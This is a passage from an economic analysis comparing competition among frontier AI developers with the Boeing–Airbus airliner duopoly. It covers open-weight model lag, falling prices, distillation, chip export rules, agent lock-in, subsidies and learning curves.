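The lag also depends on when it is measured. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) explains how the engineer Sebastian Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones on an index with fixed tests. Most open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a version of Claude that had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3, that version was 93 days old, Anthropic had released a stronger one, and no open-weight model had done better than Kimi.

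A four-month lag matters more when the leaders improve faster. Mowshowitz guesses in *On Kimi K3* that the model was six months behind in July 2026, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, but he notes that each month now brings more progress. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a four-month lag amounts to as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

Few customers can run the best open-weight models themselves. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3, for example, uses at least 64 AI chips. Most would have to rent access from a company that has the chips. But any such company can offer the same model if the model's license allows it, and this competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model.

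### What falling prices show

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of math, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a difficult science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

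The price falls fastest when a capability is new, by about 66% in three months. After two years, the decline slows to 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers briefly charge extra for a new capability until competition and better technology bring the price down. They didn't test that explanation, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes.

Followers are only partly responsible for falling prices. In the science example, OpenAI undercut one of its own models with another. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders also keep making older capabilities cheaper.

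But without competition, the leaders might not pass on those savings. In the earlier example of a product that sells 100 units when free, a monopolist whose unit cost fell from $10 to $1 would cut its price only from $55 to $50.50, while Bertrand competitors would cut theirs from $10 to $1. A monopolist might pass on more if customers responded differently to prices, but a 13-fold fall every year is much easier to explain if several companies are competing.

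The exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one math benchmark and only about threefold on another. Roodman and Bye's figure also assumes that customers always use the cheapest adequate model, but real customers switch less often and so save less.

### What customers pay for the newest models

Customers still pay a large premium for closed models. Nicolas uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models.

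| On OpenRouter | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Open-weight models, per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price relative to open price | 4.3 times | 6.2 times |
| Open-weight share of tokens | 32% | 70% |

Nicolas argues that the premium lasts because it keeps moving to a new model. He finds that Anthropic and OpenAI typically release one every eight weeks, about half the time open-weight models take to catch up.

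The premium grew in relative terms but shrank in dollars, from 93 cents to 44 cents per million tokens. On OpenRouter, followers are gaining a larger share of spending as well as of tokens. Closed models took 96% of the marketplace's model revenue in mid-2025, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Tom's Hardware, and 72% in October 2026.

OpenRouter attracts customers who like to shop around, which most companies don't do. Nicolas also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of corporate AI spending, up from 67% a year earlier.

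A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a company saves $50 each time an AI agent fixes a software fault. An open-weight model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a frontier model succeeds 90% of the time. The frontier model saves an extra $5 per attempt on average, so its developer can charge up to $6. Without the open-weight model, it could charge up to $45. If the open-weight model's success rate rose to 88%, the limit would fall to $2.

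The follower therefore limits the leader's price even though the company keeps buying the better model. But on a job that the open-weight model always fails, the leader could still charge $45, unless another frontier developer undercuts it.

### Withheld models and action against distillation

A leader could slow its followers by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers, because followers can't distill a model without access to its answers. They could still develop a similar model themselves, but without the savings from distillation. The leader would lose sales, though, and competitors might release an equally good model anyway.

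Developers are already trying to block distillation while keeping their models available. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

The safeguards seem to be partly working. The Business Times cites a source who says the safeguards helped delay GLM-5.5, a large model that Zhipu had planned to release in November 2026. Moonshot has also found it harder to get training data from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. One leader can't do much to stop distillation if others offer similar models with weaker safeguards.

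### Export rules as a barrier to followers

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, may hold Chinese followers back for longer. Chinese companies had been getting around export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send such chips to a foreign data center if they know the data center will give a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

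A developer with 750 chips could train an older model but not a new frontier model. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, repeating R1's training would take about five months, while a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

The rule also applies if someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centers that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The US government will decide case by case, so the rule's effect will depend partly on how many licenses it grants.

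Moonshot relies heavily on rented foreign chips. A source told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them all. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was about three months behind when it came out. If the frontier kept advancing and Moonshot released nothing else, it would be about nine months behind after six months and 15 months behind after a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a less extreme forecast for Chinese models generally, a lag of up to nine months.

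Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, while losing foreign compute makes it harder to train large new ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Huawei's chips can handle long training runs. Huawei's next chip will perform 2 quadrillion simple operations a second, compared with at least 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Chan expects Chinese developers to fall further behind at first but to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

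Chinese companies may also respond by making their models more efficient. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size.

The rule doesn't affect American followers, some of which have far more money than Moonshot. Amazon has released an open-weight model called Ergo, which was 175 days behind on release, and the startup Thinking Machines has a small one that ties with a Chinese model of a similar class. But developers can change their minds about publishing models. According to Epoch, Meta promoted open models in 2024 and later backed away from them, while the Chinese company Baidu switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success.

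### Products that are hard to leave

Even when a follower matches a developer's model, customers may find it hard to leave the product built around that model. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to make their profits from such products. A model alone is much easier to replace, because customers can often switch their software to another developer's model by changing little more than the settings, and they can compare models on hundreds of benchmarks.

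An agent can accumulate memories, documents, instructions and connections to a company's other software, and employees learn how to work with it. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 as a kind of digital worker. Such an agent could come to hold so much information about a company's work that the company effectively couldn't replace it.

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for AI and compares suppliers over a three-year period. The costs below are hypothetical.

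| | Bare model | Agent with the company's data and workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a replacement | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Moving records and rebuilding workflows | $0 | $800,000 |
| Retraining employees | $0 | $300,000 |
| Total cost of switching | $30,000 | $1.2 million |
| Extra the supplier could charge per year | $10,000 | $400,000 |

The supplier of the bare model can charge only 1% more than an equally good competitor before the company saves money by switching, while the agent's supplier can charge 40% more. Even a follower whose model had caught up would have to be much cheaper or better to win this customer.

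Competition could still benefit customers before they choose an agent. A developer that expects to earn an extra $400,000 a year might offer a large discount to win the contract. Companies can also demand the right to take their data elsewhere, and much of it already sits in systems such as Salesforce and SAP, which AI developers don't control. Narayanan and Kapur think common standards for connecting agents to other software could make the agents easier to replace, and they want authorities to promote such standards before customers become locked in.

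Individuals may have less bargaining power. Colville (2026) points out in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026. He counts 29 Google products, including Gmail, Maps and Android, that Gemini can draw on, and 18 at Microsoft. A newcomer with an equally good model would have trouble offering the same access.

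Followers can still help keep the market open by supplying models to independent software companies. Cursor, whose coding tool competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer, according to The Decoder. Open-weight models therefore make it easier to start a rival product, but they do little for customers who already depend on another company's agent.

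### Which prices followers can hold down

Followers have the most influence in the market for routine work that last year's models can do well enough. Several companies can supply such models, and the OECD counts eight developers competing on quality and price. For harder work, followers limit what the leaders can charge but don't necessarily win customers. For work that only the newest models can do, buyers depend on competition among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and any other developer that reaches the frontier.

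Followers don't make it cheaper to become a frontier developer, and they may reduce the number of companies that can remain one. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to develop and earns a premium only until followers match it. The developer has to earn back about $83 million a month if followers take a year, and $250 million a month if they take four months. Faster followers bring customers lower prices sooner, but fewer developers may be able to pay for the next frontier model.

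## How large airliners came to have two makers

In the early 1970s, airlines could buy large jets from Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and several European companies. Since 1997, nearly all large jets have come from Boeing or Airbus. Because of high development costs and steep learning curves, the market could support only a few makers, and European government money influenced which ones survived.

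| | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, 2015–2024 | 7,043 | 5,312 |
| Deliveries, 2025 | 793 | 600 |
| Net orders, 2015–2024 | 8,950 | 5,012 |
| Net orders, 2025 | 889 | 1,075 |
| Jets still to deliver, late 2025 | 8,754 | 6,019 |

Of the jets Airbus and Boeing delivered in 2025, Airbus delivered 57%. If the two companies were the whole market, the HHI was about 5,100, just above the minimum of 5,000 for a duopoly. Boeing won more orders than Airbus for the first time in seven years, and its lead was larger by its own count of 1,173 in its annual results (Boeing, 2026). The 2025 figures come from Airbus (2026), Boeing (2026), AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026) and, for Boeing's backlog, Reuters' *Boeing deliveries fall 17% in November, trail Airbus* (2025).

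Airbus has stayed ahead of Boeing in deliveries in 2026. In October, Airbus delivered 74 jets (German news report *Airbus-Aktie*, 2026) and Boeing delivered 46 (CAPA, *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026*, 2026). Provisional figures for November are 82 for Airbus and 43 for Boeing (Khaleej Times, *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets*, 2026).

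### From several makers to two

Boeing was well ahead long before it had only one serious rival. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) lists deliveries of large passenger jets by model, and the table gives the totals.

| Maker | 1958–1984 | Share | 1984 alone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 4,631 | 55% | 146 | 54% |
| McDonnell Douglas | 2,101 | 25% | 46 | 17% |
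| Airbus | 298 | 4% | 48 | 18% |
| Lockheed | 248 | 3% | 4 | 1% |
| Others | 1,165 | 14% | 28 | 10% |

The market was already highly concentrated in 1984, with an HHI of about 3,500, and had lost one of its main competitors by then. In the early 1970s, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had introduced the L-1011 and the DC-10, three-engine wide-bodied jets (jets with two aisles) that suited the same routes. The two planes split a market that was too small for both, and both companies lost money on them.

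Lockheed built 250 L-1011s. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) estimates that Lockheed sold them for less than they cost to produce during almost the entire 14-year production run, losing about $2.5 billion. Including another $2.5 billion in development costs, the total loss was about $20 million per plane. Lockheed then left the airliner business. McDonnell Douglas stopped making the DC-10 in 1984 and restarted on a small scale only because it could also sell a military version.

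Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium of European companies with government backing. Its first jet, the A300, sold slowly, with only 57 deliveries in the first five years. Baldwin and Krugman think a private company probably could not have succeeded with such a slow start. But sales picked up in 1979, and by 1984 Airbus was delivering slightly more jets than McDonnell Douglas.

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The US Federal Trade Commission allowed the merger because it judged that McDonnell Douglas's airliner business could no longer compete effectively. The European Commission approved it after Boeing promised not to enforce 20-year exclusive contracts with American, Delta and Continental. The merger left two makers of large airliners, but McDonnell Douglas had already been in decline for years.

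### Why a new maker starts so far behind

Boeing spent almost eight years and more than $15 billion on its 787 before it sold one, according to ITIF (2018), an American think tank. If it spread $15 billion evenly over eight years and paid 8% a year for capital, it would have owed about $20 billion when the first plane was ready. That comes to $20 million per plane if it sells 1,000, but $80 million if it sells only about 250, as Lockheed did with the L-1011.

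The first planes also cost far more to build than later ones, because workers get faster with practice. Engineers have long used a rule of thumb that each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a plane by 20%. Under this rule, the second plane costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth 64% and the 128th 21%. The *n*th costs c × n^–0.32, where c is the cost of the first.

Suppose the first plane costs $300 million to build. The 128th costs $63 million, but the average for all 128 is $91 million. If a rival already sells a similar plane for $63 million, a newcomer that matches this price loses about $3.6 billion on its first 128 planes, on top of development costs.

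Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* analyzes Lockheed's records plane by plane. The records fit this pattern at first. The 112th L-1011 took about a sixth as much labor as the first, slightly less than the rule predicts. But labor per plane then rose again, which the rule cannot explain.

Benkard's explanation is that companies lose what they have learned. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and it laid off workers in slow years. Union rules made this worse, because a single vacancy or layoff could make up to ten people change jobs. He estimates that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month, leaving 61% after a year. When it introduced a shorter version of the plane, only about 70% of its experience carried over.

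With forgetting, a maker's recent output matters more than its historical total. At Benkard's rate, experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output. A company that builds 42 planes a year ends up with the experience of about 88 planes, while one that builds 4 a year ends up with the experience of about 8. By his estimates, the larger producer needs only around a fifth as much labor per plane. A maker that loses orders therefore becomes less efficient, and can then lose more orders. But forgetting also gives newcomers a chance, because Boeing no longer gets much advantage from planes it built decades ago.

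New makers also need approval from aviation authorities before airlines can fly their planes, and approval at home does not guarantee approval abroad. The European agency, EASA, has said that its approval of China's C919 could take three to six years, according to Up in the Sky's *Komt concurrent van Airbus en Boeing naar Europa?* (2026). Even Boeing expects its 777X to enter service seven years late, in 2027, partly because of certification. At 8% a year, each year's delay on a $15 billion project adds at least $1.2 billion in financing costs.

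Airlines save money by flying similar planes, since each new type requires extra pilot training, spare parts and trained mechanics. Suppose these cost $100 million. That adds $1 million per plane to an order for 100, but $10 million per plane to an order for 10, and an airline might want only a small trial order from an unproven maker.

It is less clear how tightly these savings tie airlines to their current maker. Benkard's 2004 model leaves out switching costs because he thinks they are small. The economist Catherine Mann, commenting on Baldwin and Krugman's paper, thought brand loyalty had become less important in airlines' choice of new planes. Southwest, which flies only Boeing 737s, threatened to switch to Airbus when Boeing hesitated to upgrade the plane.

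Order backlogs now help both established makers. According to CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026* (2026), Airbus had 9,310 jets on order at the end of September 2026, or almost 11 years of deliveries at its 2026 target of 870. A backlog this long lets a company keep output steady, which Lockheed could not do. It should also make airlines more interested in a third maker, since they could wait years for a Boeing or an Airbus. But a newcomer would have to build many planes quickly while still early on its learning curve.

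### How a subsidy can change who enters

In a market with room for only one profitable maker, a small subsidy can decide which company that is. Krugman (1987) showed this in *Is Free Trade Passé?* with an imaginary 150-seat jet that either Boeing or Airbus could build. Boeing's profit comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | –5, –5 | 100, 0 |
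| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

If Boeing has a head start and commits to building the jet, Airbus would lose 5 by building one too, so it stays out. Suppose instead that, before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it builds the jet.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | –5, 5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 110 | 0, 0 |

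Airbus now makes money by building, whatever Boeing does. Boeing can see this and stays out to avoid losing 5. Airbus earns 110, and Europe gains 100 after paying the subsidy.

The outcome depends on timing and on numbers that governments rarely know. If each company lost 15 when both built, a subsidy of 10 would still leave Airbus losing 5 against Boeing. Europe would pay 10 for Airbus to earn 5 if Boeing had already committed to building. If the US government also subsidized Boeing by 10, both companies would build, and each government would spend 10 for its company to earn 5.

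Krugman did not think his example justified subsidies in general. A subsidized industry takes engineers and money from other industries that might have used them better. If the market has room for four or five firms, competition passes most of the subsidy's benefit to foreign customers. He also warned that companies would lobby for subsidies whether or not their countries benefited. To keep the example simple, he assumed that neither America nor Europe bought any of the jets, so the example leaves out what airlines and passengers gain from lower prices.

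### What Europe's support achieved

European governments lent Airbus money that it had to repay only if its planes were profitable, so they took much of the risk that shareholders would normally take. The economist Gernot Klepper also describes exchange-rate guarantees for Airbus's German partner. The company needed such protection because it sold planes for dollars but paid most of its costs in European currencies.

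The A300 had no close competitor at first, but Boeing entered in 1982 with the 767, so the real contest did not end like the one in Krugman's example. Baldwin and Krugman modeled this contest to estimate who gained from the subsidy. With a 5% discount rate, they put the subsidy's cost at about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, far below the $10 billion to $12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested.

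Without Airbus, Boeing would have charged about $70 million for a 767 in 1982, instead of $52 million. The table shows how much each region gained or lost because of Airbus, in billions of 1974 dollars.

| | Gain from lower prices | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.43 | 1.47 in subsidies | –0.04 |
| United States | 2.30 | 5.28 in lost Boeing profits | –2.98 |
| Rest of the world | 1.81 | None | +1.81 |

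Europe roughly broke even, but the world as a whole lost about $1.2 billion because two companies paid to develop similar planes. Almost all of Europe's gains came from cheaper planes, a benefit Krugman's example ignored.

These estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The main case assumes that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 2%. If it cut demand by only 1.57%, the subsidy would have cost about $300 million and European customers would have gained nearly $2 billion. Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have entered if Airbus had not. Another commentator, Richard Harris, objected that the model treated Boeing as unsubsidized, even though military contracts may have helped pay for its research.

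The study also stops before Airbus's biggest success, the single-aisle A320. By October 2025, Airbus had delivered 12,260 A320-family jets, more than Boeing had delivered of the 737. If the A300 gave Airbus the experience and customers it needed to launch the A320, the subsidy achieved much more than the study could measure. The benefits to customers would include decades of competition with the 737, at the expense of Boeing's profits.

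In 2004 the United States and the European Union challenged each other's support for aircraft makers at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO found that Europe's launch aid, meaning loans for new models on easier terms than a bank would offer, had reduced Boeing's sales, and that American support, including a tax break in Washington State, had reduced Airbus's. It let the United States retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year and the European Union against about $4 billion of American trade. In 2021 the two sides suspended the resulting tariffs for five years. By then Airbus was the larger maker, so the rulings came too late to affect how many companies survived.

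### Bombardier and COMAC

Bombardier, a Canadian maker of smaller jets, tried to enter the market with the C Series, which seats 100 to 150 people. The project ran far over budget, and Quebec's government invested $1 billion in it. In 2016, Delta ordered 75 of the jets. Boeing complained that Bombardier was using subsidies to sell them below cost, and in 2017 the US Commerce Department proposed duties of about 300% on the jets.

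New airliners normally sell below cost at first. In Benkard's simulations, a new small wide-body with three equal rivals initially sells for 33% to 79% of the cost of making one more. Trade rules that treat such pricing as unfair make it harder for newcomers to survive the first years, when they need sales to gain experience.

Airbus agreed to take a 50.01% stake in the C Series that October, without paying for it. In January 2018, the US International Trade Commission rejected the duties because Bombardier's sales had not harmed the American industry. Airbus took control anyway that July and renamed the jet the A220. Bombardier sold its last share in 2020. Boeing's complaint had helped push the jet toward Airbus, Boeing's main rival. The plane now had a stronger company behind it, but airlines had lost a possible third supplier.

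COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company, has much stronger backing. Its C919 competes with the A320 and 737, and Chinese airlines began flying it in 2023. COMAC delivered 15 in 2025, against a target it had set at 50 and later raised to 75. *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports another 11 in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of 43. Airbus delivered 547 jets in those nine months.

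On the 20% learning curve, the 43rd C919 costs 30% as much as the first C919, while the 12,260th A320 costs 5% as much as the first A320. The real gap is probably smaller, because learning slows and forgetting makes much of Airbus's early experience irrelevant. But COMAC cannot gain experience quickly at 15 planes a year.

COMAC also depends on foreign suppliers, including an American-French company for its engines. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* explains that tensions between China and the United States have made access to foreign parts less predictable. Chinese parts would give COMAC more control, but might make foreign airlines trust the plane less.

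The C919 still needs European approval. EASA pilots had nearly finished their test flights by July 2026 and found no major hardware risks, but certification had no clear date, according to sources cited in Chen's *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026). NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) links the slow approval to delays in Airbus's deliveries to China. At least 20 finished jets had to wait, and analysts thought China was pressuring European regulators, according to Up in the Sky's *Is de Airbus-blokkade uit China voorgoed voorbij?* (2026). Airbus has since delivered the jets.

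For now, COMAC sells mainly to Chinese airlines and a few small ones in Southeast Asia. Its C919 made its first scheduled international flight in August 2026, from Beijing to Mongolia. COMAC's large home market could support it for years, much as government loans supported Airbus.

### Prices, innovation and quality

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the duopoly has raised the price of planes, because Boeing and Airbus negotiate each sale privately and often include financing, spare parts and options for future orders. Most of the detailed economic research covers the years before 1997.

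Benkard's 2004 model suggests that a few competing makers can serve customers fairly well. Simulated total benefits to airlines and manufacturers were about 10% below what an ideal planner could achieve. A monopolist did much worse, producing 40% as many planes as the competing firms. Capping any company's market share at 51% reduced total benefits in 93% of simulations, by an average of 0.9%, because it held back the most efficient producer.

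But his model has nearly four firms on average, each with one type of plane. Boeing and Airbus each sell a whole range, so a price cut on one plane can take sales from the same company's other planes. The results are better evidence against capping a leader's market share than for the claim that two makers compete as hard as four.

ITIF argues that more competition would hurt innovation, because each maker would spread its development costs over fewer sales. Benkard's results partly support this. In his model, an ideal planner spent about 30% less on new planes than the competing firms did, so some of the firms' spending was wasteful duplication. But competition also gave airlines more planes to choose from than a monopoly did.

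Airbus relied on new technology to win customers from Boeing. The A320, for example, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically. But both companies still base their best-selling jets on old designs, the 737 from the 1960s and the A320 from the 1980s.

Neither company can build planes as fast as airlines want them. Airbus delivered 863 jets in 2019 and has not matched that since. To reach its 2026 target, it would have to deliver 160 in December, but its best month so far was 138. Boeing has said it will miss its target of 500 for the 737. More manufacturers might have built more factories, but that would not have solved Airbus's shortage of engines, which come from another industry with few suppliers.

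The strongest complaint about quality concerns the 737 MAX. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the model. Software Boeing had added could repeatedly push the nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing had not described this software in the pilots' manuals. It wanted to limit the training pilots would need to move from older 737s, and had promised Southwest $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training.

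It is hard to say whether too little competition or too much was to blame. Boeing could expect many airlines to accept an updated 737 because they had only one other large supplier. But Boeing had first planned to wait and build an all-new plane, and it approved the MAX in 2011 only after Airbus offered more efficient engines on the A320 and customers threatened to switch. Competition brought airlines a more efficient 737 sooner, but it probably encouraged Boeing to cut corners.

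Airlines punished Boeing. In 2020, its canceled and doubtful orders exceeded new ones by 1,026. But many airlines could not easily leave, because Airbus had a waiting list of several years and they would have had to retrain their crews. A third large maker with planes to spare might have taken some of those customers.

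## How well the airliner comparison fits AI, and what fits better

Frontier AI has some of the same high costs that left only two makers of large airliners, but its products change much faster and are easier to replace. The comparison supports a forecast of few AI developers better than one of exactly two. Cloud computing, which three companies dominate, is a closer match.

### Who compares AI with airliners

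Few writers have developed the comparison at length. People who expect an AI duopoly mostly argue from spending, revenue or access to capital. Ovaciones' *El duopolio de la IA* picks OpenAI and Anthropic because 35.2% and 30.6% of the American companies in one dataset were paying them in March 2026, compared with 4.3% for Google. The column treats these figures as shares of spending, although one company can pay several developers. Bug's *OpenAI i Anthropic grade duopol povijesnom brzinom* picks the same pair because Epoch estimated their annual revenue in early 2026 at about $24 billion and $19 billion, far ahead of the other companies it tracked. By December, Pejic had replaced OpenAI with Google.

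*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison with airliners. It proposes that a group of countries create a public AI company modeled on Airbus. It compares today's AI industry with the airliner industry of the 1960s, which it describes as effectively a duopoly of Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. It also cites a 2024 Spanish newspaper article that called for a European "AIbus." *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) mentions Airbus more briefly, along with the physics laboratory CERN, as a precedent for its own proposal.

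The airliner comparison supports a forecast of an AI duopoly only to the extent that the causes of the airliner duopoly are also present in AI. It supports the case for a public AI company only if that company could get what Airbus needed to succeed.

A public AI company could succeed without preventing a duopoly. Airbus broke into a market led by two American companies, and the market still ended up with two makers. The market's HHI, a measure of concentration, has risen from about 3,500 in 1984, when Airbus was still small, to about 5,100 now.

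### Does AI share the causes of the airliner duopoly?

| Cause | Large airliners | Frontier AI | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High development costs relative to sales | A new jet can cost $15 billion before the first delivery | Costs are similar, but sales have grown much faster | Partly |
| Long product generations | Makers sell a design for decades | Leading developers release a model every few weeks or months | No |
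| Learning from production | Practice makes jets cheaper to build | Experience helps research, but others can copy the results | Partly |
| Certification | A new jet needs years of tests and approvals | Developers can usually release a model without a license | No |
| Switching costs | Airlines need new training and spare parts | Costs are low for models and higher for agents | Partly |
| State backing | European loans kept Airbus going | Leaders rely mostly on private money | Partly |
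| Powerful suppliers | A few companies make the engines | A few companies supply chips and cloud services | Yes, more strongly |

Development costs for airliners and AI are similar in size. Developing Boeing's 747 cost the equivalent of $10 billion to $20 billion today, according to Tan and colleagues. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive AI training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion.

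A successful AI model can earn its cost back much sooner than a jet. Lockheed never recovered the development cost of the L-1011 in 14 years of production. In an example Amodei gave Patel, a developer spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion. But the developer is already spending $10 billion on its next model, so the company as a whole loses money.

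Rapid growth has made these costs easier to bear. AI sales grew at least 36-fold in three years, while Boeing and Airbus delivered only about five times as many jets in 2025 as all makers did in 1984. If growth in AI sales slows before growth in development costs does, the AI market will look more like the airliner market.

The comparison fails most clearly on the length of product generations. Boeing worked on the 787 for almost eight years before it delivered one. Anthropic and OpenAI each typically release a model every eight weeks, a pace that would produce about 50 models in that time. Each release gives a developer another chance to take the lead. Newsbeast's *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which draws on reporting by Axios, describes several changes of position within about half a year. Google's models overtook OpenAI's, Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue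 from businesses, and then OpenAI regained top benchmark positions with GPT-5.5.

Airliner makers change rank much more slowly than AI developers. In 1984, 14 years after its founding, Airbus delivered only a third as many jets as Boeing. Anthropic took about five years to pass OpenAI in total revenue.

Short model generations also make it easier for a developer to drop out of the frontier group. McDonnell Douglas kept selling jets through years of decline, whereas an AI developer that misses a few releases soon has nothing that customers will pay extra for. The number of companies at the frontier could therefore shrink quickly, even while the remaining ones keep overtaking each other.

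A new airliner maker's first planes cost several times as much to build as an established maker's, because the new company is still learning how to build them. A new AI developer has no such handicap in serving customers, since the first copy of a trained model works as well as the millionth. Tan and colleagues add that a new AI company can start from a published model, whereas nobody in 1965 could simply copy a Boeing 707.

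AI developers get better at research with experience, but some of what they learn spreads to competitors through papers, employees who change jobs, and distillation. This could change if AI does more of the research, because a developer's best unreleased models might then give it a lasting advantage, like the one an airliner maker gets from production experience.

Most AI developers don't need anything like the approval that aviation authorities give a new jet, and requiring it is a controversial idea. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (the DMV is the American office that issues driving licenses), Kahn (2026) replies to Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

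An industry can thrive under safety rules and still be hard to enter. Suppose a license required $50 million of tests for each model. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic sold that much about every six and a half hours. For Moonshot, the tests would cost a third as much as the Indonesian chip deal it abandoned. A rule that exempted smaller developers would be less of a barrier but would leave some capable models untested.

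How hard it is to switch suppliers depends on what the customer buys. An airline that keeps its planes for 25 years replaces about 4% of them a year, so changing makers takes a long time. A company that pays for AI by the token can send half its requests to another developer tomorrow. According to Newsbeast, many corporate technology teams now avoid long commitments so that they can change suppliers as models improve. However, *First Class, Business, Coach*, a 2026 essay that compares AI with airlines, estimates that replacing the model behind a business application takes from weeks to a few months of testing and adjustment. An agent that runs much of a company's daily work could be as hard to replace as a fleet of planes.

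Governments have funded a smaller share of frontier development in AI than they did in airliners. Sam Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI had sought public funding before turning to private investors, but had found no interest. Tan and colleagues, who quote him, count more than $18 billion in public commitments to AI infrastructure across the G7 countries in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic and its founders raised nearly six times as much in November 2026 alone. Governments can also protect leading developers without giving them money, through measures such as American export controls, which limit the chips that Chinese competitors can use.

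Suppliers have more power over AI developers than engine makers have over Boeing and Airbus. *Building LLMs is probably not going be a brilliant business*, an essay from late 2024, compares AI developers with airlines, and Nvidia with Boeing and Airbus. Only two companies sell large jets, so they can charge airlines high prices. The essay argues that Nvidia has even more power over AI developers than Boeing and Airbus have over airlines. That was an exaggeration, because Google already had its own chips. Anthropic now uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia, which weakens the argument further.

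AI's suppliers also have interests that engine makers don't. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to developers, own shares in them and sell competing models. ProMarket warns that cloud providers could combine financing with exclusive rights to reshape the market without a merger. But these companies may also keep more developers in business. Two large backers of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, later backed Anthropic. A cloud provider might rescue a struggling developer to protect a large contract, or buy the developer outright. The number of independent developers therefore depends partly on what a few suppliers decide.

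Mergers have mattered less in AI than in airliners so far. *On Labs and Fabs* found in 2024 that companies across the AI supply chain were gaining ground on direct competitors mainly by growing rather than by buying them. Boeing, by contrast, bought its last large American competitor.

### Why two?

High costs and powerful suppliers are good reasons to expect few frontier AI developers, but not exactly two. Even the airliner market might have ended up with a different number. Airbus might have failed without European subsidies, and McDonnell Douglas might have lasted longer if it hadn't merged with Boeing in 1997.

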